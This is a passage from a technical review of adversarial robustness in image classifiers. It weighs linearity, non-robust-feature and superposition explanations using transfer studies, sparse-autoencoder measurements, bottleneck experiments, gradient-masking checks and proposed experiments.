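Attacks made on small networks work on larger ones, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the networks differ in other ways too. The effect of training is clearer, as attacks made on adversarially trained networks transferred better to both kinds of target, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Comparisons within a column are more reliable than those across a row, because adversarially trained networks usually start with lower clean accuracy.

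A simple linear model reproduces the difference within each column. Suppose an ordinary network's gradient has one part shared by all networks and an equally large part, at right angles to it, that is unique to that network. The cosine between two ordinary networks' gradients is then 0.5. If adversarial training removes the unique part, the cosine rises to 0.71 between a robust network and an ordinary one, and to 1 between two robust networks.

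Each account could explain the vulnerability that models don't share. Linearity could attribute it to the noise-like component of the weights, the non-robust features account to brittle patterns that only some networks learn, and superposition to interference between features whose overlaps depend on the random start. Interference fits well because adversarial training reduced superposition in the toy networks. Awad and colleagues instead suggest that adversarial training leads networks to learn similar robust features, which become a shared weakness. The attack budget is four times the one in the ImageNet benchmark, so the attacks may alter features that people can see. That would also fit the entanglement of robust and non-robust features, which Springer and colleagues used to design targeted attacks that transfer well.

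Comparing networks with different training objectives doesn't show which explanation is right either. Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between networks trained with labels and networks trained without them. The different objectives could lead networks to learn different brittle patterns, or could change which features matter most and therefore how a network packs them. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports a method for making perturbations that each work across different datasets, tasks and versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Both explanations fit this result, since CLIP models have a similar training objective.

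### Measuring similarity directly

If shared geometry causes transfer, attacks should transfer better between networks whose internal representations are more similar. Klause and Bunzel tested this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which takes the same set of examples and compares how similar their activations are to one another in each network. A score of 1 means the two patterns of similarity match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

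The CKA similarity between pairs of convolutional networks averaged 0.45 and ranged from 0.32 to 0.57. A decision tree predicted transfer success with over 90% accuracy for some types of attack, but results varied across other subsets of the data. This is a weak test because the range of similarity is so narrow. CKA also compares relationships between pictures, whereas the interference account concerns overlaps between features.

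*AnchorRep* (2026) deliberately changes similarity as a defence for language models. It trains a small set of extra weights so that the model's activations on harmful prompts have low CKA with those of a second, fixed model. If transferred attacks then failed while direct attacks worked as well as before, similarity would be a likely cause of transfer. But the extra training also changes the model's answers and could make the model harder to attack in general. CKA can also fall without reducing transfer, as in the stretched pentagon example, where stretching can lower the score between two networks that still share every attack.

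## What measurements on trained image networks show

The designers of a toy network know its features because they put them in the data. Nobody has a list of the features in a photograph classifier, so researchers can't count them or calculate their overlaps. Researchers also can't read the features directly from a layer's weights, because a feature can lie along any direction in the layer's activation space. Gorton and Lewis say there is no direct way to measure superposition in real models. Researchers have instead used two proxies, reconstruction error and the effective number of features, both of which depend on sparse autoencoders.

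### Two stand-ins for superposition

A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's $N$ activations, $h$, into $D$ dictionary entries, where $D$ is usually several times $N$, and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z$$

Training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$. The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activations $\hat{h}$, and the second penalises large entries of $z$, so that only a few are active for any one image. A variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the layer's activation space, and researchers hope that these directions match the features the network uses.

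Gorton and Lewis use the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. They argue that a layer with more superposition has more features for the dictionary to cover and more of them active at once. Its features also overlap more, so the autoencoder is more likely to substitute one strong feature for another or omit a weak one. If two autoencoders are limited to the same number of active entries, the one with the larger error should therefore belong to the layer with more superposition.

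The other stand-in comes from Bereska and colleagues, in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They add up each entry's activity over many pictures, divide by the total to get a share $p_i$, and take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

This is the effective number of features. If four entries have equal shares, $F$ is 4. If one entry has 70% of the activity and three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. A layer with $F$ greater than $N$ counts as having superposition.

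Bereska and colleagues checked the estimate on 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into 5 dimensions, where it correlated at 0.94 with the value calculated from the true weights. On another artificial task, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew when λ was at least 0.1. With λ at 0.01 it kept growing, because the autoencoder split single features into ever finer pieces. They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings, and don't treat $F$ as a literal count.

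### Robust networks are easier to reconstruct

Gorton and Lewis compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with publicly available versions adversarially trained on ImageNet at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8, 16 or 32 active entries. For each number of active entries, the more robust networks had lower reconstruction error. They base their claim that robustness controls superposition in a real network on this result.

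*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) also reports a lower error for the robust model, in one layer of another pair of models. The error was 1.129 for the robust model and 1.160 for the standard one, a reduction of 2.65%, and three autoencoders with different random starts gave almost the same figures. The reduction was about 12% after the activations were normalised, so the direction of the effect looks reliable but its size depends on how the activations are scaled.

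Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations, so a simple difference in scale can't explain their result. They say they have no hypothesis other than superposition for what could lower the error. Another possible explanation is that an adversarially trained network learns to ignore fine detail that an attacker could alter, so its activations may vary in fewer ways from picture to picture. That would make them easier to compress, whether or not the features overlap.

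The paper gives the widths of its ResNet-18's four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, but those are the widths of a ResNet-50. The last stage of a standard ResNet-18 has a width of 512. The discrepancy doesn't affect comparisons between networks of the same design, but it leaves the size of the dictionaries uncertain, because they were eight times as wide as the layer.

### Robust networks can use more features

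Bereska and colleagues measured how PGD training changes the effective number of features, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes. They varied the number of classes and the size of the network.

| Network | Task | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks | 2 classes | Rise, up to double |
| Small networks | 3 classes | Rise at a budget of 0.1, then fall at 0.3 |
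| Small networks | 10 classes | Fall, by up to 60% |
| One hidden layer, 8 units or filters | Any number of classes | Fall |
| One hidden layer, 512 units or 64 filters | Up to 10 classes | Rise |
| ResNet-18, early layers | CIFAR-10 | Fall, by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, late layers | CIFAR-10 | Rise, up to fourfold |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter of the width, late layers | CIFAR-10 | Little change |

They conclude that a network adds features for defense when it has capacity to spare for the task, and drops features when it doesn't. Width has a strong effect in ResNet-18, where a straight line explains 93% of the variation, but this result is based on only four widths. The effect of task difficulty was statistically clear in convolutional networks (p below 0.02) and less clear in fully connected ones (p about 0.09). Some results remain unexplained, such as the rise and fall with three classes.

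Both groups could be right. Sorting photographs into a thousand classes is a hard task for a ResNet-18, so by this rule adversarial training should make it use fewer features, as Gorton and Lewis inferred. But the late layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 used up to four times as many features after adversarial training, so by this measure robustness doesn't always require fewer features.

### Neither stand-in measures overlap

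The results may conflict less than they seem to, because the proxies measure different things. Reconstruction error depends mostly on how many features are active in each image, while the effective number of features depends on how many are in use across all the images.

Suppose two layers have 512 dimensions each, and the features within each layer are orthogonal. The first layer has 500 features, used equally often, but only 8 are active in any image. The second has 64 features, and 32 are active in every image. A TopK autoencoder keeps 8 entries, and its dictionary consists of exactly these features. If all active features have equal strength, the autoencoder reconstructs the first layer's activations perfectly but loses 75% of the squared length of the second layer's activations.

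The layer with 500 effective features therefore has no reconstruction error, while the one with 64 has a large error. Neither layer has any superposition, but the 64-feature layer appears to have more of it when judged by error and less when judged by effective features. Adversarial training would produce both groups' findings if it made features more specialised, so that a network had more of them but used fewer for each picture.

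The effective number $F$ can also change while the feature directions stay fixed. If 10 of 100 entries share 90% of the activity equally and the other 90 share the rest equally, $F$ is about 17. If all 100 are equally active, $F$ is 100. The angles between the directions are the same in both cases, so an attacker who can activate the features directly has the same overlaps to exploit.

The abstract of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* overstates the paper's result by presenting it as contradicting the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. The paper later leaves the causal connection open. Neither an increase in $F$ nor a lower reconstruction error shows whether interference increased or decreased.

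### What attacks do to the active features

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary entries in ResNet-18 respond to clean and attacked images. If attacks work by slightly activating many overlapping features, the count should be higher for attacked images. These are the averages over 100,000 images per condition.

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
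| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.3 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.2 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.4 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.8 |

The count rises everywhere and nearly triples in the last stage under PGD. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that repeated gradient steps exploit interference that builds up from layer to layer.

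The FGSM results are harder to explain this way. FGSM images activated more entries than PGD images at the first convolution, but only 2% more than clean images in the last stage. If FGSM fooled the network nearly as often as PGD did, then a wrong answer doesn't require many extra features in the last stage. If FGSM often failed, the small increase is unsurprising. Telling these cases apart requires splitting the counts by whether each attack succeeded.

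PGD might also raise the count for a reason unrelated to overlap. An attack that continues after the network's answer has changed can push the last stage into a state that no photograph produces. An autoencoder trained on ordinary activations has no entry that fits such a state, so it may have to combine many entries to reconstruct it. The extra activity would then reflect a gap in the autoencoder's training data rather than features that the network uses.

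Bereska and colleagues warn that an autoencoder's training data should match the data it is used on. They also measured attacked pictures, and the difference between the counts for clean and attacked pictures varied unpredictably in their networks, from negligible to substantial.

### Whether autoencoders work on attacked pictures

Stevinson and colleagues collected 10,000 pictures that a CLIP model classified correctly but misclassified after an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.02. They then replaced the activations of one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model as usual. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

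| Picture | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| With random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

Without the autoencoder, accuracy was 100% on clean images, 0% on attacked ones and 98% on noisy ones. Up to layer 8, the reconstruction preserves almost everything that determines the network's answer, including the effect of the attack. At layer 11, it causes errors on 14% of the clean images and restores the correct label on 11% of the attacked ones. A random error would rarely produce the correct label out of a thousand, so the autoencoder probably removes part of the perturbation at that layer.

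This test shows that the autoencoder preserves the information, but not that the active entries are the right ones. The autoencoder has 49,152 entries for 768 dimensions, so it can write the same activations as a sum in many ways. It could reproduce the attack accurately with a combination of entries that corresponds to nothing in the network. Stevinson and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary.

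*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) gives some reason to trust the entries on natural pictures. It scored how well each entry matches a broad category of object, using DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Of 491,520 entries, 593 scored above 0.75, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions. The entries also remained useful for classifying pictures from outside the training distribution. But an attack that uses interference would activate features in combinations that never occur naturally, even in unusual photographs, and autoencoders are least well tested on such combinations.

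### Overlap between classes in the last layer

The final layer of a classifier avoids this problem because its weights specify a direction for each class. Stevinson and colleagues used this by inserting a bottleneck of varying width just before the final layer of a vision transformer. The directions for ten classes must overlap heavily when the bottleneck has two dimensions, but hardly need to when it has ten.

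For an attack $\delta$ that changes the answer from class $s$ to class $t$, they calculated two numbers for every class $c$:

$$a_c = \nabla_x z_c \cdot \delta \qquad\qquad r_c = w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

Here $z_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $w_c$ is its direction. The value $a_c$ is how much the perturbation raises that score, as estimated from the input gradient. The value $r_c$ is how much class $c$ overlaps with the direction from source to target, calculated from the final layer's weights alone. In one example, an attack that changed the predicted class from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

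The researchers measured the correlation between the two lists, leaving out $s$ and $t$ because including them would inflate the correlation. The table gives the results at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The last column is a rough baseline that isn't from the paper and is explained below.

| Test set | Bottleneck width | Average overlap | Correlation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
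| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

The correlation falls as the bottleneck widens, as predicted. It also fell from 0.80 to 0.33 in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%, so lower accuracy in the narrow networks can't explain the drop.

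They found a similar pattern without a bottleneck. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, makes a network's activations concentrate in fewer dimensions. When they increased weight decay twentyfold, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerability by accident. Tanay and Griffin's results with linear classifiers suggest the opposite, since weaker regularisation tilted the boundaries closer to the data. The weight-decay results don't show which view is right, because they are correlations rather than measurements of robust accuracy.

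### Why some correlation is bound to appear

Much of this correlation follows from the chain rule. Write $h$ for the bottleneck's activations and $J$ for the matrix of rates at which they change with each number in the picture. The score of class $c$ is $w_c \cdot h$ plus a constant, so its gradient with respect to the picture is $J^\top w_c$, and

$$a_c = (J^\top w_c) \cdot \delta = w_c \cdot (J\delta)$$

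Therefore $a_c$ is the dot product of a class direction with $J\delta$, the first-order change that the attack makes in the bottleneck, and $r_c$ is the dot product of the same class direction with $w_t - w_s$. An attack towards $t$ has to push the activations along $w_t - w_s$ to raise the target's score relative to the source's. If $J\delta$ points roughly that way, the lists of $a_c$ and $r_c$ values will be similar.

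A single gradient step under an ℓ2 budget is proportional to $J^\top(w_t - w_s)$, so the change in the bottleneck is proportional to $JJ^\top(w_t - w_s)$. If the earlier layers carry changes equally well in every direction of the bottleneck, $JJ^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the correlation is exactly 1, unless all the $r_c$ values are equal. The derivation requires only a differentiable network with a linear final layer, so it holds however the earlier layers store features and whether or not overlap helped the attack succeed.

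The baseline in the table is the correlation expected if the attack moves the bottleneck activations in a random direction, subject only to the condition that the target class gains on the source class. If the class directions are random too, this correlation is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi m)}$ for a bottleneck of width $m$. It falls as the bottleneck widens because a wider space has more directions unrelated to the class difference. The measured values are mostly well above the baseline, so the attacks follow $w_t - w_s$ more closely than random movement would, as expected of attacks that use the gradient.

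The lowest value, 0.16, also has a geometrical explanation. Ten directions spaced as evenly as possible have a pairwise overlap of −1/9, or about 0.11 in magnitude, and the measured average was 0.12. In a perfectly even arrangement, each of the other classes overlaps equally with the source and the target, so all the remaining $r_c$ values are zero. The measured directions were close to this arrangement, so only small irregularities remained to produce a correlation.

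The image networks also differ from the toy networks, where the attacker changed the inputs for unrelated classes and overlap turned these changes into a gain for the target. In the image networks, the correlation concerns the scores of unrelated classes. Raising the score for "ship" does not help "car" beat "truck". It is a side effect of moving through a space where features overlap, so it can be perfectly predictable without being the reason the attack works.

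### Widening the bottleneck hardly helps

A better test is whether networks with less overlap are harder to attack. Stevinson and colleagues report the relevant figures for CIFAR-10, although they use them to check whether narrow bottlenecks simply make networks worse at everything. They compare robust accuracy under PGD attacks at 2/255 with accuracy on images altered by blur, noise, weather effects and other common corruptions. The last column of the table divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy.

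| Bottleneck width | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | Robust accuracy | Robust share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 15% |

Accuracy on corrupted images rises and falls with clean accuracy, but robust accuracy is low at every width. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that a targeted geometric mechanism better explains the vulnerability, which isn't a general result of reduced capacity.

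The same reasoning counts against overlap in the final layer as an explanation. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten, which reduced the number of classes per dimension from five to one, cut the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12. Yet robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points, while clean accuracy rose by more than 30. Among the images a network classified correctly, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell. In the two-dimensional toy networks, by contrast, relieving the crowding made nearly all attacks fail.

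This doesn't refute the interference account as a whole, because the bottleneck affects only the overlap between classes in the final layer. The transformer's earlier layers may still crowd thousands of features into 384 dimensions. An attack exploits whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, so fixing a minor one changes little. If that explains the result, overlap in the final layer is a minor weakness in these networks, even where the profiles correlate at 0.89. A perturbation budget of 2/255 may also be too large to reveal moderate differences in undefended networks.

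Widening the bottleneck in the transformers could also let through more non-robust features, which might cancel the benefit of reduced interference. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compressed images to a chosen number of components before classifying them. Keeping more components improved clean accuracy but made the classifiers easier to attack, which the paper attributes to extra non-robust features.

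### How the three accounts explain adversarial training

On the linearity account, adversarial training works by making the loss rise more slowly in every direction the attacker can use. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got nearly the same benefit by penalising the gradient directly. A network can make the loss rise more slowly by learning smaller or smoother weights, with as many features as before or fewer. The account therefore leads to no firm prediction about autoencoders, and neither group's results count against it.

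According to the non-robust-feature account, training on adversarial images teaches a network to stop relying on brittle patterns. The experiments with rebuilt images support this, since changing the data alone produced some robustness. If the network used fewer patterns, its activations would be easier to reconstruct. But the number of features could still grow if the network had room to replace the patterns it dropped. Bereska and colleagues suggest that richer features, closer to those people use, may replace shortcuts.

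According to Gorton and Lewis, ordinary training keeps interference between features low on the average image, while adversarial training has to keep it low on the worst image an attacker can make. Their toy networks stored fewer features when trained adversarially, but a larger network might instead arrange its features more safely. The account therefore makes a prediction about the overlaps an attacker can exploit, rather than the number of features, and no proxy used so far measures those overlaps.

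Feature purification, as Allen-Zhu and Li described it, would also make a robust network's activations easier to reconstruct. If adversarial training removes the faint mixture of other features from each unit, fewer units respond weakly to features other than their own, and an autoencoder with a fixed number of active entries reconstructs the activations with less error. That could happen in a network with plenty of spare dimensions, so even the ResNet-18 result doesn't require a shortage of dimensions.

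The contrast between early and late layers on CIFAR-10 is the most specific finding about real networks for an account to explain. Bereska and colleagues propose that early layers process low-level patterns that tiny perturbations can easily change, so training has to prune them, while late layers represent the content of the picture and can safely add features. This proposal is close to the non-robust-feature account. Interference alone could explain the contrast only if the harmful overlaps were mostly in the early layers, but Gorton and Lewis found the largest increase in active features in the last stage.

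## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Six experiments could help separate the three accounts. The table gives what each account predicts.

| Experiment | Linearity | Non-robust features | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the layers, with the same data and task | Little change, unless gradients grow relative to score gaps | Little change, unless the network learns more brittle patterns | Less vulnerable if overlap falls |
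| Remove brittle patterns from the data | Less vulnerable only if gradients shrink relative to score gaps | Less vulnerable, even if overlap stays the same | Less vulnerable only if overlap falls |
| Change overlap, with equal gradient size and clean accuracy | No change if score gaps also match | No change | Less overlap, less vulnerable |
| Relabel attacked inputs in a task without brittle patterns | No firm prediction | New model doesn't learn the true classes | New model learns them with random targets, but probably not with fixed ones |
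| Split attacks into autoencoder features | No firm prediction | Attacks raise features that predict the target on clean pictures | Attacks raise many features unrelated to the target |
| Make features sparser, with the same number of inputs | No change | No change if features predict the label equally well | More vulnerable as the network stores more features |

The linearity account makes the fewest firm predictions because it takes a network's weights as given and doesn't explain how training produces them.

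### Gradient masking

Four of these experiments compare how vulnerable different networks are, and a failed attack can invalidate such a comparison. Gradient masking occurs when a network seems robust only because misleading gradients keep the attack from finding the network's adversarial examples.

Suppose a two-class network scores the right class 5 points above the other. The gradient of the usual training loss is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class, here about 0.7%. Multiplying every score by 30 leaves the network's predictions unchanged but reduces that probability to about $e^{-150}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then fails because it has no gradient to follow, although the nearest adversarial example is as close as before.

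ReLUs can hide gradients too. When Stevinson and colleagues added ReLUs to the output of their toy classifier, the scores for some classes in the smallest network were stuck at zero from the start of training, so they left that network out of their results. The gradient of a stuck score is zero, so a gradient attack can't use it to raise the score, even if a somewhat larger change to the input would.

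Athalye and colleagues identified the problem in 2018 and broke many published defences with only a few changes to the attack, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, note. Several checks can expose it:

- Raise the budget until the attacker could turn any picture into any other. If robust accuracy doesn't fall to zero, the attack is broken.
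- Compare PGD with a single gradient step. PGD should do at least as much damage.
- Try attacks that don't use the network's own gradients, such as Square Attack or attacks transferred from another network. If they beat PGD, the gradients are misleading it.
- Attack the score gap instead of the loss, which solves the problem in the rescaling example.

Researchers need to run these checks on every network they compare. For example, if an orthogonality penalty masked one network's gradients, that network would seem to be robust because its features overlapped less.

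### Widening the layers

Widening a layer gives the network more dimensions in which to represent features, but it doesn't change the non-robust features in the data. The interference account therefore seems to imply that widening a network will make it more robust. The existing evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from adversarially trained networks.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, varied the width of each stage in a three-stage, 34-layer network on CIFAR-10. Narrowing the last stage from 640 channels to 256 raised robust accuracy to about 54%, while narrowing either of the earlier stages lowered it. Narrowing the last stage further, to 128 channels, also reduced robustness. They also tested 125 combinations of stage depths and found that some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust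 than others with over 80 million.

The result for the last stage is the opposite of what interference predicts if narrower layers have more overlap. But nobody measured the overlap in these networks, and a narrower stage may simply learn fewer features. Huang and colleagues instead point to the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change to its input. For random weights, they prove that its expected value is at most

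$$\prod_j \left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ is the typical size of its weights. If the weights stay the same size, going from 256 units to 640 in two neighbouring layers raises the factor for the weights between them by 58%. If the weights shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{h}$, as engineers usually arrange at the start of training, the factor is always 2. The theorem therefore shows that width is harmful only if training keeps the weights from shrinking, and even then it gives only an upper limit.

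Wu and colleagues split robust accuracy into two conditions. The network must classify a picture correctly, and no allowed perturbation may change its answer, which they call stability. They trained networks of different widths with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's predictions under attack. As width increased, accuracy on clean pictures rose but the share of stable predictions fell steadily, and a half-width network was slightly more robust overall than the full-width one. However, the penalty was equally strong at every width, and the team found that wide networks benefit from a stronger one.

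Stability alone can mislead, because a network that gives every picture the same label is perfectly stable. A better way to compare two networks is to take the pictures that both classify correctly and measure how often each network still gets them right under attack.

The effect of width may also depend on how large the network already is. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves that greater width reduces average robustness in networks with too few parameters for their data and increases it in networks with more than enough. This result concerns average rather than worst-case perturbations, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks.

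Doubling the width of two neighbouring layers also quadruples the number of weights between them, which is a further confound. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue that studies of architecture rarely limit model capacity, which makes it unclear where robustness comes from. They compare designs with equal numbers of parameters. But with that number fixed, widening one layer requires shrinking another part of the network.

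None of these studies controls the number of features, which a test of the interference account requires. Researchers could fix this number by choosing 500 entries from a sparse autoencoder trained on one network. They would then train new networks to classify pictures and to output those 500 values from a layer of 100, 250 or 500 units. The weights that read out the values would show how much their directions overlap. If vulnerability stayed the same while overlap fell, that would be strong evidence against the interference account for that layer. Stevinson and colleagues found little benefit from widening the layer before the classifier, but they controlled only the class directions, not the features in earlier layers.

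### Removing brittle patterns from the data

Ilyas and colleagues have already run half of the second experiment. They trained ordinary networks on pictures rebuilt to keep only a robust network's features and found that the trained networks were somewhat robust, but didn't measure overlap. Measuring both robustness and overlap could give any of four results.

| Overlap | Vulnerability | Likely reading |
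|---|---|---|
| Same | Lower | The missing patterns caused much of the vulnerability |
| Lower | Lower | Either explanation could be right |
| Lower | Same | Neither the missing patterns nor the lost overlap mattered much |
| Same | Same | Another cause dominates, or rebuilding didn't remove the brittle patterns |

Training on the rebuilt pictures is quite likely to reduce both feature overlap and vulnerability to attack, which would leave the cause unclear. A network trained on pictures with fewer useful patterns has less to store, so its features may overlap less even if overlap does no harm. Researchers could then train narrower networks on the rebuilt pictures until overlap returned to its original level. If the added robustness remained, the removal of the patterns would explain it. If it disappeared, overlap would be the better explanation, provided that the narrower networks were still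 as accurate on clean pictures.

Another confound is that an adversarially trained network produced the rebuilt pictures, so a new network trained on them may learn some of its other properties along with its robust features. Blurring the original pictures instead would remove some fine patterns without involving any network, but it would also remove useful detail and might leave other brittle patterns in place.

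The choice of task matters because researchers can directly measure overlap only between class directions. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, whose directions easily fit at right angles in a layer of 512 units. ImageNet would be a better test because its 1,000 class directions can't all be at right angles in such a layer.

### Changing overlap at equal gradient size

An orthogonality penalty is an extra term in the training loss that discourages directions from overlapping. If each direction $\hat{w}_i$ has length 1, a simple version is

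$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \beta \sum_{i \neq j} \left(\hat{w}_i \cdot \hat{w}_j\right)^2$$

where β sets its strength. The aim is to compare networks that differ in overlap but have equally long gradients and equal clean accuracy.

The experiment needs care because overlap makes a network vulnerable partly through the gradient. In a nearly linear network, the smallest ℓ2 change that flips an answer is the score gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient. Scaling up the right-angled network from the pentagon example to match the pentagon's gradient raises its score gap to 0.39, against 0.21 for the pentagon, so the pentagon network is still more vulnerable because its gap is smaller. If an experimenter matched the gaps as well, the same size of change would flip both networks' answers whether or not overlap matters. Only a task with a known true class could still show a difference, because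 the attack on the right-angled network would change the true class too.

The penalty also has less effect than one might expect. With $k$ directions in $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap can't be lower than

$$\frac{k - m}{m(k-1)}$$

when $k$ exceeds $m$. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this limit corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.20, while random directions already have a typical overlap of 0.22. The penalty can therefore reduce overlap by only about a tenth unless the network drops features, which would change what it knows as well as how it stores it.

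A better experiment would start with a layer wide enough for every feature and increase the overlap. Researchers could fix the feature directions in advance at several levels of overlap and train the rest of the network around them. They would have to make the overlaps uneven. If every pair of directions had the same positive overlap, activating an unrelated feature would raise all the class scores equally and leave the gaps between them unchanged, so an attacker couldn't exploit the overlap even if the average were high.

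Existing methods don't separate the effect of feature overlap from that of gradient size. Huang and colleagues mention attempts to limit the Lipschitz constant by keeping weight matrices close to Parseval tight frames, which stretch every input direction about equally, but note that later work found experimental and theoretical limitations. Such a constraint changes gradient size and overlap together. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowers its estimate of superposition. It also suggests constraining superposition with softmax linear units, a type of activation function, and then measuring robustness. Either method could change the gradient too, so researchers would need to check its length.

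### Relabelling without brittle patterns

The relabelling experiment is the best evidence for non-robust features, but a calculation suggests that interference alone could reproduce the version with random targets. The toy classifier of Stevinson and colleagues is a good place to test this, because the researcher can recompute the true class after every attack. They don't report a relabelling experiment, but it would need only small networks and four training sets:

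1. Attacked inputs with random target labels.
2. Attacked inputs with fixed target labels.
3. Inputs with the same fixed labels, attacked without changing the evidence for either the source class or the target class.
4. Unaltered inputs with the same fixed labels.

The experimenter would then train a new network on each set and test it on clean inputs. The network trained on the last set should learn the wrong classes, which gives a baseline for the others. If the network trained on the first set classified clean inputs correctly, that would show that the random-target result doesn't require brittle patterns.

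The fixed-target set matters most. The calculation predicts that a very simple learner will learn the wrong classes from it, but a trained network might do better. If a trained network learned the true classes, the fixed-target result on photographs would no longer be good evidence for brittle patterns. If networks of several designs all failed, interference would still not easily explain the 43.7% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues got on CIFAR-10.

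A failure could also come from the way the toy data are built. Most inputs are exactly zero, while an attack leaves many of them at small values such as 0.02. A network with ReLUs could learn to rely on these small values and then fail on the clean test inputs, which lack them. Adding a little random noise to all inputs, clean and attacked, would hide the small values. The attack must also stay within the allowed range. If inputs can't go below zero, the attack can't make most of its downward changes, and the calculation no longer applies exactly.

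### Splitting attacks into features

The fifth experiment asks what an attack on a real photograph changes inside the network. Suppose that a sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations with entries $z_i$ and directions $d_i$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the score gap between target and source with respect to those activations. To a first approximation, the attack changes the gap by

$$\sum_i \Delta z_i \,(d_i \cdot g) + g \cdot \Delta e$$

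where $\Delta z_i$ is the change in entry $i$ and $\Delta e$ is the change in whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Each term in the sum is one entry's contribution to the wrong answer.

Researchers could then measure how well each entry predicts the target class on clean photographs. If the entries that predict "cat" supply most of the change when an attack makes the model classify a dog as a cat, that favours non-robust features. If most of the change comes from hundreds of entries for things like gravel and brickwork, that favours interference. The reconstruction error term has to be small, or the largest contribution could be missing from the list.

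Stevinson and colleagues took a first step in their CLIP study. For clean, attacked and noisy pictures, they plotted how many entries were active, how strong those entries were and how much the sets of active entries overlapped. They did this for both the model's summary of the whole picture and its average over small patches, with a high and a low threshold for counting an entry as active. They present the plots as exploratory.

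One of the study's measures is Jaccard similarity, the number of entries active in both pictures divided by the number active in either. If 30 entries are active in a clean picture, and an attack switches off 5 and adds 15 others, the similarity is 25/45, or 0.56. The similarity is the same whether the 15 new entries respond to cat fur or to gravel. The study shows how to collect the right data, but its measures don't relate the entries to the target class, so they don't distinguish the explanations.

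The choice of layer could also mislead researchers. Suppose that interference from gravel and brickwork features in an early layer falsely activates a feature for whiskers. An autoencoder in a later layer would correctly show whiskers as active, and the attack would look as if it had added real evidence for a cat. Researchers would have to find the earliest layer in which entries for the target rise and then work out which earlier entries raised them. They could test this by resetting the suspected entries to their clean values and running the rest of the network. If resetting gravel and brickwork made the whiskers feature inactive, interference would be the likely cause.

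### Making features sparser

Gorton and Lewis have already varied sparsity in networks that reconstruct their inputs, but a classifier would match the original problem more closely. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* also calls for manipulating sparsity directly in synthetic tasks.

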